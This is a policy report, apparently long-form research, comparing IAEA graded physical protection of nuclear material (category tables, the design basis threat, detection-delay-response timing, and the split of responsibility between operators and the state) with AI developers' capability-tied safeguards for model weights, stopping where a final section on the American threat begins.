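# Graded Physical Protection of Nuclear Material as a Model for AI Safeguards Tied to Capability

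## What is graded physical protection, and why compare AI safeguards with it?

Physical protection means measures to stop people from stealing nuclear material or sabotaging nuclear facilities. These include fences, locks, alarms, guards, staff vetting, computer security and plans for calling in armed help. A graded approach scales these measures to the harm that a successful attack could cause. A store of plutonium needs armed guards and several barriers, while natural uranium needs little more than prudent management. The main international guidance, known by its document number, INFCIRC/225, comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons.

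Some AI companies now follow similar policies, which call for stronger protection when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. These policies are a few years old, while nuclear regulators have spent about fifty years working out how much protection is enough, against whom, and who gets to decide. That longer experience is the main reason to compare the two.

### Theft, sabotage and the attacker's clock

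Theft of nuclear material matters chiefly because the thief might build a bomb. Lackner and Kara (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might manage a crude device using information that is already public. The main bottleneck is therefore getting the material. The quantities involved are small. For example, Category I, the most dangerous class, begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium. A thief might also want material simply to scatter it.

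A saboteur could release radiation far beyond a nuclear power plant's fence by disabling the right systems, without removing any material. Lackner and Kara point to Chernobyl, which was an accident, for a sense of the possible scale. Walls alone do not prevent sabotage by insiders. In a smaller case in 2014, someone inside the Doel-4 plant in Belgium sabotaged it, and investigators never identified the culprit. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recounts the episode and adds that insiders took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known.

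A protection system has three functions: detection, delay and response. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012), a training course that the US laboratory Sandia National Laboratories gave in Malaysia, explains them in terms of time. Detection begins when a sensor trips, but it is complete only when a person has looked at the alarm and judged it real. Obstacles then delay the intruder while guards or an outside force receive the message, arrive, and interrupt and defeat the intruder.

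The system succeeds if

assessment time + response time < time the intruder still needs when the sensor trips.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an intruder needs 1 minute to cut the fence, 2 to cross the yard, 5 to get through the building wall, 10 to open the vault and 4 to leave with the material, 22 minutes in all. Guards need 2 minutes to assess an alarm and 15 to arrive. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the guards arrive after 17 minutes, in time to stop the theft. If the first sensor is on the vault door, the intruder needs only 14 more minutes and leaves before they arrive. A thicker building wall would not help in the second case, because it would delay the intruder before anybody knew about the attack. Since a facility with impressive barriers can still fail this way, nuclear security specialists care a lot about testing the whole system and not only its components.

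### From an expert panel to Revision 5

The recommendations began with a panel of experts convened by the IAEA's Director General. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) dates the first published version to March 1972. The IAEA issued an expanded version in 1975 as information circular INFCIRC/225 and revised it in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011. Accounts differ by a year on the last two dates; the ones given here follow the IAEA's list of publications.

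Revision 1 of the document already had a table sorting nuclear material into categories. Revision 4, in 1999, introduced the design basis threat, an official description of the adversaries that a protection system must defeat, and gave sabotage its own chapter. Revision 5 is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as Nuclear Security Series No. 13. It is the current version, though the IAEA has begun a limited revision.

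Revision 5 was the first revision after the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet its draft did not contain the word "terrorism". Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010), in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, attribute this to the design basis threat, which already let a state plan for whatever attackers it thought likely. All three were Australian regulators, and one had attended the drafting meeting. They also point to a small edit with large effects. Earlier versions let states lower the category of intensely radioactive material because the radiation would incapacitate a thief. Revision 5 advises states to think carefully before doing this if the adversary they plan for is willing to die. It was also the first version to name force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary attacks a facility. Its objectives rose from two to four,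 with recovering missing material and limiting damage from sabotage becoming separate goals.

### What binds a state, and who does the work

INFCIRC/225 is advisory, so a state does not break international law merely by ignoring it. It gains force when other instruments refer to it. All of Australia's uranium supply agreements oblige both parties to apply it to the material they cover, as Everton and colleagues report, and the United States and Canada have similar provisions. According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile* (2024), the plan for the next revision, many states also cite the recommendations in national law, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, use them as the standard of effective protection for certain exports.

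The IAEA's newer guidance is arranged in tiers, with principles at the top and technical detail at the bottom. Fitting INFCIRC/225 neatly into this structure would have meant moving much of its detail to lower tiers. The drafters kept the detail in INFCIRC/225 because, as Everton and colleagues explain, a supplier state needs something specific enough to hold its customer to.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987, but it dealt mostly with international transport and covered what to protect more than how to protect it. An amendment that the parties adopted in 2005 extended it to domestic use and storage and to sabotage. It also added twelve Fundamental Principles, including the graded approach, that the IAEA's board had endorsed in 2001. The amendment still lacked the ratifications it needed in 2010 but has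 since entered into force, and its parties held a conference in 2022. Those parties are therefore legally bound to grade protection, but most of the detail on how to do it remains advice unless a supply agreement or national law makes it binding.

Those principles divide the work among three parties. The state has overall responsibility. It passes the laws, assesses the threat and assigns the jobs. Its competent authority, a regulator independent of the industry, licenses and inspects facilities and can impose penalties. The operator holds the licence, runs the facility and must make the protection work, though the shipper takes on that role during transport. The IAEA writes recommendations and sends peer-review missions, more than 100 of them since 1996 by NTI's count, but it cannot license or fine anybody.

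### Two meanings of "safeguards"

In the nuclear field, "safeguards" usually means the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state is not diverting material to weapons. Physical protection, by contrast, is what a state itself does to guard against thieves, saboteurs and disloyal staff. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently, since the supply agreements that make INFCIRC/225 binding are often called "safeguards agreements".

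AI companies use "safeguards" differently, to mean the measures that keep a capable model from being stolen or misused. The two meanings can be confused. For example, the AI company Anthropic has described a "nuclear safeguard" that is a classifier and does not involve inspecting states. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations with an AI model and flags worrying ones about nuclear matters. In a test on synthetic conversations, it caught almost 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. From here on, "safeguards" has the AI meaning unless the text says otherwise.

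### What AI companies are guarding

The AI models at issue consist mostly of their weights, the numbers a developer sets by training a model on very large amounts of data. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy because they are stored in computer files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because a thief who has them can use the model for almost anything, unrestricted by the developer's monitoring and refusals.

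The worry is about particular abilities, called dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or speeding up AI research itself. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. This kind of policy is called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two recommendations from one framework, in which protection rises with ability: security level 2 for a model that can greatly help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for one that crosses a threshold for automating machine-learning research.

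AI safeguards come in two kinds. Security measures keep outsiders and disloyal employees from copying the weights. Misuse safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifier, apply to people who are allowed to use the model but may ask it for something harmful.

Physical protection resembles securing model weights far more closely than it resembles controlling misuse. This is an inference from how the two fields work, but a fairly safe one. Nuclear operators keep the public away from their material, whereas AI developers sell the public access to their models, so the person to worry about is often a customer who already has access. The closest nuclear equivalent of that customer is the insider, and NTI considers INFCIRC/225's treatment of insider threats too thin.

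The comparison is imperfect even for model weights. Stolen plutonium is missing from storage and police can search for it, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. One of the four objectives of Revision 5, to locate and recover missing material, therefore has no good counterpart for AI, which makes preventing theft more important.

### Who has made the comparison

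People often compare AI with nuclear technology, but rarely with the guarding of nuclear material. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They fall into four groups: the early governance of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of the groups centres on physical protection. The closest work is a 2024 paper by Stein and colleagues, which Hatz cites for its attention to cybersecurity at nuclear facilities. The review may have missed some work on physical protection, because Hatz's example search terms include "arms control" and "IAEA" but not "physical protection". However, Hatz also followed the reference lists, which would probably have turned up a sizeable literature if one existed.

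*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, describes the graded approach along with detection, delay and response. Its concern, however, is whether AI could help someone break into a nuclear site. Lackner and Kara, whose report came out of the same series of workshops, share this concern and found that the nuclear security and AI communities had so far had little to do with each other. Neither paper proposes nuclear protection as a pattern for protecting AI models.

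*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares US security regimes in several industries, including nuclear power, to see what might suit AI developers. One of its principles is proportionality, under which requirements rise with risk, and this is essentially the graded approach. The report also notes that AI companies' own commitments to scale safeguards with capability are not legally binding. A developer bound only by such commitments does the operator's job and much of the competent authority's as well. The report could not conclude which regime gives the best security, because there was too little public data on how well the regulated firms actually perform.

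Other work borrows single ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that protections for weights become stricter as models become more capable, but it takes its scale from RAND's five security levels, not from INFCIRC/225. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) draws on the nuclear power industry's use of defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, for reactor safety. It concludes that the principles help but the model does not transfer to AI. Operators can put a reactor in a safe state by shutting it down, and reactor accidents follow a limited number of patterns, whereas AI systems can fail in many more ways.

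AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison altogether, arguing that because AI is a general-purpose technology, policy modeled on nuclear policy would raise false hopes of controlling who gets it. This is a strong argument against a treaty to stop AI from spreading, but a weaker one against physical protection, which does not depend on limiting who may own the technology. Physical protection requires only that whoever holds something dangerous guard it in proportion to the danger. A narrower version of the objection still applies, though. If the same ability makes a model both dangerous and useful, judging how dangerous it is may be much harder than weighing plutonium.

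None of these works compares INFCIRC/225 itself with AI safeguards piece by piece. The comparison here is an inference from two separate sets of documents, and it involves four parts of the nuclear scheme. The category grades material by what a thief could do with it, and a capability threshold grades models in roughly the same way. The adversary is the attacker the protection has to defeat. RAND similarly ties its security levels for AI to the attackers they should stop, from cybercrime syndicates up to states. The requirement is what the regulator demands of the operator, either a named measure, such as a certain kind of barrier, or a result, such as defeating the stated adversary. AI frameworks also contain requirements, but mostly the company writes them for itself. The test checks whether the protection works, and its most demanding form is a mock attack on the facility. AI developers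 can pay hackers to try to steal their weights and testers to try to coax forbidden answers out of their models. Neither exercise shows that the safeguards are sufficient unless someone has first decided which attacker the testers represent.

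## How does the category of nuclear material fix its protection?

An operator deciding how well to guard its nuclear material first has to work out the material's category. The IAEA's recommendations set protective measures for each category, so the category determines most of the protection required. According to the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), a guide to implementing Revision 5 of those recommendations, the categories reflect how hard it would be to make a nuclear explosive from the material. They cover only theft for that purpose. The IAEA has a separate scheme for sabotage and separate guidance on theft by someone who wants to scatter the material.

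### The category table

These are the thresholds in Revision 5. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, copied them into its regulations as *Appendix M to Part 110*.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
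| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel that started as natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium (below 10%) or thorium | None | All, unless the state chooses another category | None |

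The masses for uranium count only the uranium-235, the isotope a bomb maker wants, and not the uranium-238 mixed with it. So 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% and about 5.6 kg enriched to 90% both count as 5 kg. Natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium and quantities too small for Category III need only prudent management.

The table uses four properties of the material: type, enrichment, quantity and irradiation. Type comes first because a bomb needs less plutonium or uranium-233 than uranium-235. Enrichment matters because natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, which behaves almost identically to uranium-238 in chemical reactions. A thief with low-enriched uranium would therefore need enrichment equipment, which is very hard to build. This helps to explain why uranium enriched below 20% never reaches Category I, however much of it an operator holds. A thief with plutonium mixed into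 uranium, by contrast, could separate the two chemically. Quantity matters because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, but smaller amounts still deserve some protection because a thief might come back for more. Irradiation makes fuel dangerous to handle and so harder to steal.

The IAEA also names chemical form and degree of dilution among the factors that determine how useful material is to a bomb maker. The table uses neither, although a state may take them into account. Most of the debate about the table concerns this omission.

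### What each category adds

Revision 5 contains one set of protective measures for all three categories, a second for Categories I and II, and a third for Category I alone. An operator with Category I material should meet all three sets.

Category III material should be in a limited access area, a part of the site where the operator controls who comes in. The operator should be able to detect an intrusion there and send enough guards to deal with it.

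For Category II, the operator should also put a protected area inside the limited access area, surrounded by a physical barrier and intrusion sensors. Guards should search people, vehicles and packages entering and leaving. Guards should be on duty and staff should monitor the alarms from a central station 24 hours a day.

Category I material should be kept one layer deeper, in an inner area within the protected area. Each boundary gives the operator another chance to detect intruders and delays them further. According to the IAEA's guide, higher categories should have better components at each layer as well as more layers.

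### When several buildings count as one

Suppose that a site has three buildings inside one protected area, and each holds 2 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more. Each building on its own is in Category II, because 2 kg is more than 1 kg and less than 5 kg. But paragraph 4.8 of Revision 5 tells operators to consider adding together the material in a group of buildings. If a thief could take all of it in one attack, the total is 6 kg and the material is in Category I. Several things then change:

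- The operator should keep the uranium in inner areas, with their own barriers, alarms and entry checks.
- Uranium in storage should go into a strong room, a hardened room that stays locked and alarmed.
- Nobody should work unobserved in an inner area. The usual way to ensure this is a two-person rule, under which each person can see what the other is doing.
- The operator should test the whole system at least once a year, with exercises such as a mock attack.
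- The state should set the protection against its design basis threat.

The operator could avoid the higher category by shipping more than 1 kg of the uranium-235 elsewhere, which would bring the site back under 5 kg. Under the IAEA's guide, the regulator may also accept that one thief is unlikely to reach every building. This could be because each building has its own protection system and the guards could fight off attacks on all of them, or because different groups of employees control the buildings, so a disloyal worker in one would have no access to the other two. An operator may also estimate how much material a thief could gather in a given time.

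Adding up is harder when a site has several kinds of material. The guide's first method divides each mass by its own Category I threshold and adds the results:

(plutonium + uranium-233) / 2 kg + uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more / 5 kg

If the sum is 1 or more, the whole stock is in Category I. For example, 1 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium are each in Category II, but 1/2 + 4/5 = 1.3, so together they are in Category I. With 0.5 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235, the sum is 0.75. The operator then repeats the calculation with the Category II thresholds, gets 3.5, and puts the stock in Category II. The IAEA lets states use other formulas.

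Without a rule for adding up material stored in different places, an operator could avoid the expensive requirements by dividing its stock among several rooms. The rule depends on a judgement about the thief, because a large gang with vehicles might be able to steal from three stores in one raid when a small gang could steal from only one.

### The discount for radioactive material

The last row of the table puts used low-enriched fuel in Category II, although the same fuel is at most Category III when fresh. The IAEA's guide explains why. A reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium, typically about 1% of the fuel's weight. At that rate, 200 kg of used fuel contains 2 kg of plutonium, and operators usually store used fuel in large quantities, so the plutonium would normally put it in Category I. The fuel drops one category because it is also intensely radioactive.

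Fuel originally in Category I or II may get the same reduction if its dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour, measured one metre away with no shielding. (A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation.) At that rate, a person handling the fuel would begin to suffer serious health effects in less than an hour. The scheme's designers assumed that this would deter thieves, and specialists call such material "self-protecting".

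Radiation from fuel at the threshold is a weak barrier against a thief who does not mind being hurt. Ten minutes at a distance of one metre would give the thief a dose of about 0.17 gray, too little to cause radiation sickness. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote in the Belfer Center's *What Kind of Material Needs What Level of Security?* (2014) that careful time-and-motion studies had reached a similar conclusion. Disabling a thief during the theft would take many tens of sieverts per hour (for this kind of radiation, a sievert equals a gray). The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, changed its rules accordingly, and its sites can now lower protection only if the radiation would probably stop a thief before the theft was complete.

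Paragraph 4.6 of Revision 5 cautions states about attackers who are willing to die, but it keeps the discount. The IAEA's guide repeats the caution and notes that some modern attackers have shown they will risk death. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues argue in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* that almost any state's threat assessment should include such attackers. They would turn the caution into a recommendation that states usually refuse the discount unless the radiation would incapacitate a thief during the theft. This seems right, since the original reason for the discount does not apply to a suicidal attacker.

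The table classifies material without considering who might steal it, but placing used fuel in a lower category makes sense only if the thief wants to live. A state could plan for suicidal attackers, apply the table correctly, and still guard used highly enriched fuel as Category II, even though its own threat assessment contradicts the reason for doing so. Capability thresholds for AI models carry the same risk, because they describe a model but depend on assumptions about the person misusing it, such as how much that person already knows.

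Used fuel becomes less radioactive with age, so a state that lowered the fuel's category because of its radioactivity may eventually have to raise it again.

### Why sabotage has a different scale

A category that suits the risk of theft can be a poor guide to the risk of sabotage. Fresh highly enriched fuel may be in Category I because a thief could make a bomb from it, but blowing it up would release little radiation. After time in a reactor, the same fuel is harder to steal and may drop to Category II, but sabotaging it could do far more damage.

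For sabotage, Revision 5 grades protection by consequence. The state sets two thresholds, one for "unacceptable" radiological consequences and a higher one for "high" radiological consequences. It can express them as an amount of radioactive material released, a dose to a person at the site boundary, or damage to the reactor core. The operator then works out what would happen if a saboteur attacked each possible target. Under paragraph 5.4, the operator should assume that the attack succeeds and ignore any protection already in place.

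This instruction prevents circular reasoning. If the operator could take its own guards into account when assessing the hazard, a well-defended reactor would appear to be a minor hazard and would qualify for weaker defences. The theft rules are looser, since having separate guard forces can excuse an operator from adding together the material in its buildings.

Two thresholds divide the results into three bands. If sabotage could cause high consequences, such as a large release affecting people well outside the site, the operator should identify the vital areas, the places a saboteur would have to reach, and give them the strongest protection. Between the two thresholds, the state can scale its requirements to the possible harm. Below the lower threshold, the operator should still lock up safety equipment and control access to it.

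Estimating consequences for every target takes work, so the IAEA's guide also offers a rougher scale based on a reactor's thermal power. Above 100 megawatts, sabotage could cause severe health effects off site. Between 2 and 100 megawatts, people nearby might need urgent protection, and at 2 megawatts or less the danger is mostly within the site. The guide's example of a large reactor has a 3,000-megawatt core, far above the 100-megawatt threshold. Power is an imperfect measure because the harm also depends on the plant's design, the form of the radioactive material and where people live.

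There is no international table for sabotage like the one for theft. Member states had not accepted a common scheme as of December 2010, according to slides from an IAEA workshop held just before Revision 5 came out. Each state sets its own thresholds, so two similar reactors in different countries may have different protection. Clarifying these thresholds is on the work list for Revision 6.

### Should the form of the material count?

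In August 2002 the United States helped fly 48 kg of uranium enriched to 80% out of the Vinca research institute in Serbia. 1,200 armed troops guarded the drive to the airport. The shipment contained about 38 kg of uranium-235, more than seven times the Category I threshold. But Bunn points out in the Belfer Center piece that the same material at a US Department of Energy site would have been in Category III and needed hardly any security.

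The difference arises because the department also considers the material's form. It assigns each form an attractiveness level, meaning how useful it would be to a bomb maker. EFCOG's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014), guidance from a group of the department's contractors, says this level depends mainly on the effort needed to convert the material into a usable form and on features, such as radioactivity, that make it hard to handle. The category depends on both the attractiveness level and the quantity.

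Staff at the NRC wanted to do something similar for civilian sites, and Borchardt (2009) made the case to the agency's commissioners in *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking*. The NRC's table treated 5 kg of highly enriched uranium metal the same as 5 kg spread through a railcar of contaminated soil. A bomb maker might use the metal directly, whereas the uranium in the soil would need a lot of processing. According to *Application of materials attractiveness in a graded approach to nuclear materials security*, stealing a Category I quantity of plutonium oxide would be substantially worse than stealing fresh mixed oxide fuel in the same category. Mixed oxide fuel is a blend of plutonium and uranium, so a thief would need more time to turn it into a weapon.

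Overprotecting the soil costs money, but Borchardt also worried about exemptions from the rule. Operators applied for them and the NRC granted them one by one, often for reasons the public could not see because they involved classified information. Security was therefore inconsistent, even though the table looked simple. A finer scale would also give operators a reason to keep material in less dangerous forms, because their security would cost less.

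It is harder to decide how far dilution should lower a material's category. The NRC staff expected MOX to drop to Category II or III, partly because plutonium is a small share of the fuel's weight and partly because complete fuel assemblies are hard to carry. Bunn opposed this, arguing that any group able to build a bomb from pure plutonium could probably manage the easier job of extracting plutonium from fresh MOX. The NRC had concluded in the 1970s that this extraction required "relatively modest facilities and effort". The IAEA's guide gives a typical plutonium content of about 7% for MOX, so about 29 kg of fuel contains the 2 kg that would count as Category I. A thief with a vehicle could move that much if they could get it out of the assembly. Bunn and colleagues favour taking chemical form into account, but they reject proposals to guard MOX no better than low-enriched uranium, which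 a thief would have to enrich to make a bomb.

Some critics also find the table too lenient. It keeps uranium enriched to 19% in Category II whether an operator has 10 kg of uranium-235 or a tonne. Several small reactor designs need fuel enriched to close to this level, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium. The NRC has proposed stricter protection for this fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* criticizes most of the proposed rule but supports this part, arguing that the fuel is more dangerous than regulators had assumed.

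The best defence of the simple table is that people can apply it without much argument. A regulator needs the mass, the isotopes and a radiation reading, and the operator's accounting records should already contain most of that. Borchardt conceded that the existing approach was easy to use and cautious enough for every form of material. If so, its mistakes mostly just cost money. The exceptions are the radiation discount and the treatment of 19% uranium.

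*Graded Safeguards* (1994) describes the Department of Energy's rules for judging attractiveness as general and "sometimes based on arbitrary criteria". The technical basis for the NRC staff's proposed tables was in a classified enclosure. An international version would have to either reveal something about bomb making or ask most regulators to accept thresholds they could not check. The table in the current recommendations also appears in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, so changing only the recommendations would leave states with two conflicting tables.

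As a compromise, the IAEA's guide has states start from the simple method and lets them adjust protection for the material's form or dilution after a documented evaluation of the likely effect on a thief. This seems sensible, although it relies on the same kind of case-by-case decision that Borchardt complained about.

Several states already wanted the table reviewed "as soon as possible" in 1989, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Revision 2). The thresholds for Categories I and II of unirradiated material in that document are the same as today's. The main change since then was to move used low-enriched fuel, which had kept the category of fresh fuel, up to Category II. Bunn and colleagues report that years of international discussion about adding chemical form to the table have produced no clear consensus. The IAEA's *Document Preparation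 Profile*, its plan for Revision 6, does not list the table among the gaps to fix, though it leaves room for other topics. NTI does not include the table among its priorities either. The IAEA aims to publish Revision 6 in 2029, when the Category I and II thresholds will be at least forty years old if the drafters leave the table unchanged.

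## How is the design basis threat drawn up, and who answers for attacks beyond it?

How strong guards and barriers need to be depends on the attacker. A steel door that keeps out a thief with hand tools all night may barely slow a trained team with explosives. For its most dangerous material and facilities, a state therefore draws up a design basis threat, which describes the attackers to plan for, both outsiders and insiders. The IAEA recommends that states consider one for theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could cause high radiological consequences. For less dangerous sites, a state can use a looser description called a representative threat statement.

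The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out the method. A state first assesses who might attack its nuclear sites, then turns the assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks.

### The national threat assessment

Police, intelligence agencies, the armed forces, customs and the nuclear regulator contribute what they know, and operators report incidents at their own sites. Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, so the IAEA also suggests looking at attacks on other critical infrastructure. Analysts judge how far to trust each piece of information by considering whether its source is trustworthy and understands the technical side.

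The analysts try to describe each adversary by at least twenty attributes. These include obvious ones, such as numbers, weapons and explosives, and ones that are easier to overlook, such as where the group gets its money, whether it has local sympathisers and whether it could coerce an employee. The analysts should also include credible abilities that no attacker has shown yet, because protection designed only for known threats may fail against later ones. The assessment does not cover how these adversaries might attack a particular site, which the operator works out later.

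### Five tasks

The authority first screens out adversaries who do not matter. Suppose a state's assessment lists a gang of metal thieves, an armed militant movement that has never mentioned nuclear sites, and an extremist network with a sympathiser working at a reactor. The authority starts with ability. If the metal thieves could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences even if they tried, it can drop them. It then considers motive and intention. The extremists clearly stay on the list. The militants are a harder case because they have weapons but no known interest in nuclear sites, and the IAEA advises caution about dropping a highly capable group only for lack of known interest. The authority should record why it excluded anyone and reconsider if new information undermines the reason.

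Under paragraph 6.11, the authority should ignore a site's existing defences when it draws up the design basis threat. If it left out the militants because the reactor's guards would beat them, the operator could reasonably cut its guard force to match the weaker threat, and the militants could then win. The IAEA's rule for grading sabotage targets prevents the same kind of circular reasoning.

The second task is collating, or grouping the remaining adversaries into a few types, such as "terrorists" or "criminals", and describing each type. The attributes matter more than the labels, which are only for convenience. Paragraph 6.16 rules out simply combining the worst attribute of every group, because the combination has to be one that could realistically occur in a single adversary. An attacker with an army's weapons, a spy agency's patience and a lone extremist's ability to go unnoticed probably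 does not exist, and preparing for one would waste money that could be spent defending against more likely attacks.

The attributes assigned to attackers can conflict. When NRC staff revised the American threat in 2003, they decided against adding more attackers, partly because a larger group would be more likely to be caught before it struck. They also limited the weight each attacker would carry, since a heavily loaded person moves slowly. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide what is realistic, and an optimistic judgement lowers the protection at every site.

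In the third task, the state adjusts the assumed threat for policy reasons. It may raise the threat above what the intelligence supports, to allow for poor data or for attackers who will improve over time. It may also lower the threat because of cost, after weighing the benefits of a facility against the harm from a successful attack and the price of preventing one. It may compare that price with what it spends on protecting explosives, dangerous chemicals or biological agents, so that it doesn't use too much of a limited budget on one hazard and neglect another that is just as serious. It may also consider public confidence and the worries of neighbouring countries.

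A design basis threat is partly a forecast and partly a decision about how much protection to buy. An operator who can defeat it has met the state's requirement but may still be unable to stop the attackers who actually exist.

The fourth task is to tailor the description to a particular facility or activity. A site beside a river may need to consider boats, and a shipment may face different dangers on different routes. Finally, other authorities and affected parties comment, and the lead authority decides the final wording.

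### What the document contains

An appendix to the IAEA's guide gives a blank form for a design basis threat. The state completes it once for armed attackers and once for unarmed ones. The main entries are these, with the overlapping ones combined:

| Entry | What the state fills in |
|---|---|
| Aim | Theft, sabotage or both |
| Number | How many attackers |
| Funding | Low or high |
| Insider help | Active or passive, violent or non-violent, and the insider's role, such as security guard, maintenance worker or system administrator |
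| Tactics and planning | Stealth or force; ability to stage a diversion, attack in several small groups at once, or combine a cyberattack with a physical one |
| Commitment | Whether the attackers are willing to kill, and whether they are willing to die |
| Route | Air, road, rail, water or underground |
| Weapons and explosives | Kinds of weapon, from knives to automatic weapons; type and quantity of explosives |
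| Tools | Hand tools, power tools or equipment already on the site |
| Cyber skills | Use of standard software, malware or tools the attackers write themselves; knowledge of office or process-control systems |
| Supply chain | Whether the attackers can influence it |
| Persistence | Whether they can keep up an attack for a long time or repeat it |

The operator then uses the form to write attack scenarios for its site, in cooperation with the regulator. Each scenario covers the route the attackers would probably take, how long each barrier would delay them and how likely the sensors are to detect them. The operator needs these estimates to work out whether its guards would arrive in time.

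A completed design basis threat would help an attacker, so the IAEA tells states to protect it as sensitive information. The United States publishes part of its version. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, know enough to find the right equipment, may have help from an insider, and can attack in one group or several. The public text omits their number and the size of their bombs, which are in separate "adversary characteristics documents" that only people with clearance and a need to know may read.

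Critics called this secret rulemaking. The NRC answered that the secret documents are guidance with no legal force, and that the public rule contains everything an operator must obey. That answer is a bit hard to accept, because the NRC's mock attacks on power plants use the attacker numbers, weapons and quantities of explosives specified in the detailed threat. Those details therefore largely determine what a plant prepares for. The arrangement does have the clear advantage of speed, since the NRC can change the documents without a new rule as long as the changes stay within the public text.

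### Where the operator's duty ends

A realistic threat assessment will almost always include some attackers whom a plant's guards could not stop. Under paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 of the IAEA's guide, the state chooses a level of attacker capability above which it, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for the response. The design basis threat stays below that level. The state should still plan for the stronger attackers, and the operator may still have to help stop them or limit the damage.

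The state sets the design basis threat by weighing cost and disruption at the site against its ability to respond. A less demanding threat level costs operators less, but it works only if soldiers or police can reach the site before the attackers finish. If they cannot, the state has accepted responsibility for attacks it is unable to stop.

The United States drew a line of this kind in 1967, before it had a design basis threat for power plants. *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations, exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing measures for the specific purpose of protection against such attacks, whether the enemy is "a foreign government or other person". Regulators at the time were thinking of Cuba, which they feared might attack a nuclear plant in Florida.

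After 2001 the NRC did not use section 50.13 to excuse plants from preparing for al-Qaeda, although the group might have counted as an enemy of the United States. In 2007 the NRC explained that the section concerned attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who they are or who sponsors them. A group with abilities beyond the design basis threat is the government's responsibility, whether or not it is an "enemy".

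The NRC sets the design basis threat at the largest threat against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend. That limit depends partly on the law, since private guards generally have only the weapons that civilians may own. A 2005 law lets the NRC authorise more sophisticated weapons for guards, and the NRC said that it could raise the design basis threat if guards became more capable.

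The NRC's decision on attack from the air shows how the standard works in practice. About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule asked for a barrier against aircraft, such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables set up at a distance from the reactor buildings. The NRC refused, reasoning that actively defending against an aircraft takes military weapons such as air defence missiles, which are the job of the Department of Defense. Plants instead had to prepare to limit the damage from a crash, for example by keeping the reactor core cool after a large fire. Engineering studies of a few plants found it unlikely that an airliner would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

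Several commenters asked the NRC to state clearly where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that everyone should use whatever resources an attack required. It added that it has no power to put plants under federal guards or to demand that the military protect them. So the NRC can tell operators where their duty stops, but it cannot order anyone to take over beyond that point. Joint exercises and agreements with the police help, but they are weaker than the assignment of responsibility that the IAEA recommends. AI companies may face a similar gap if foreign states try to steal their models.

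### The dispute over the American threat

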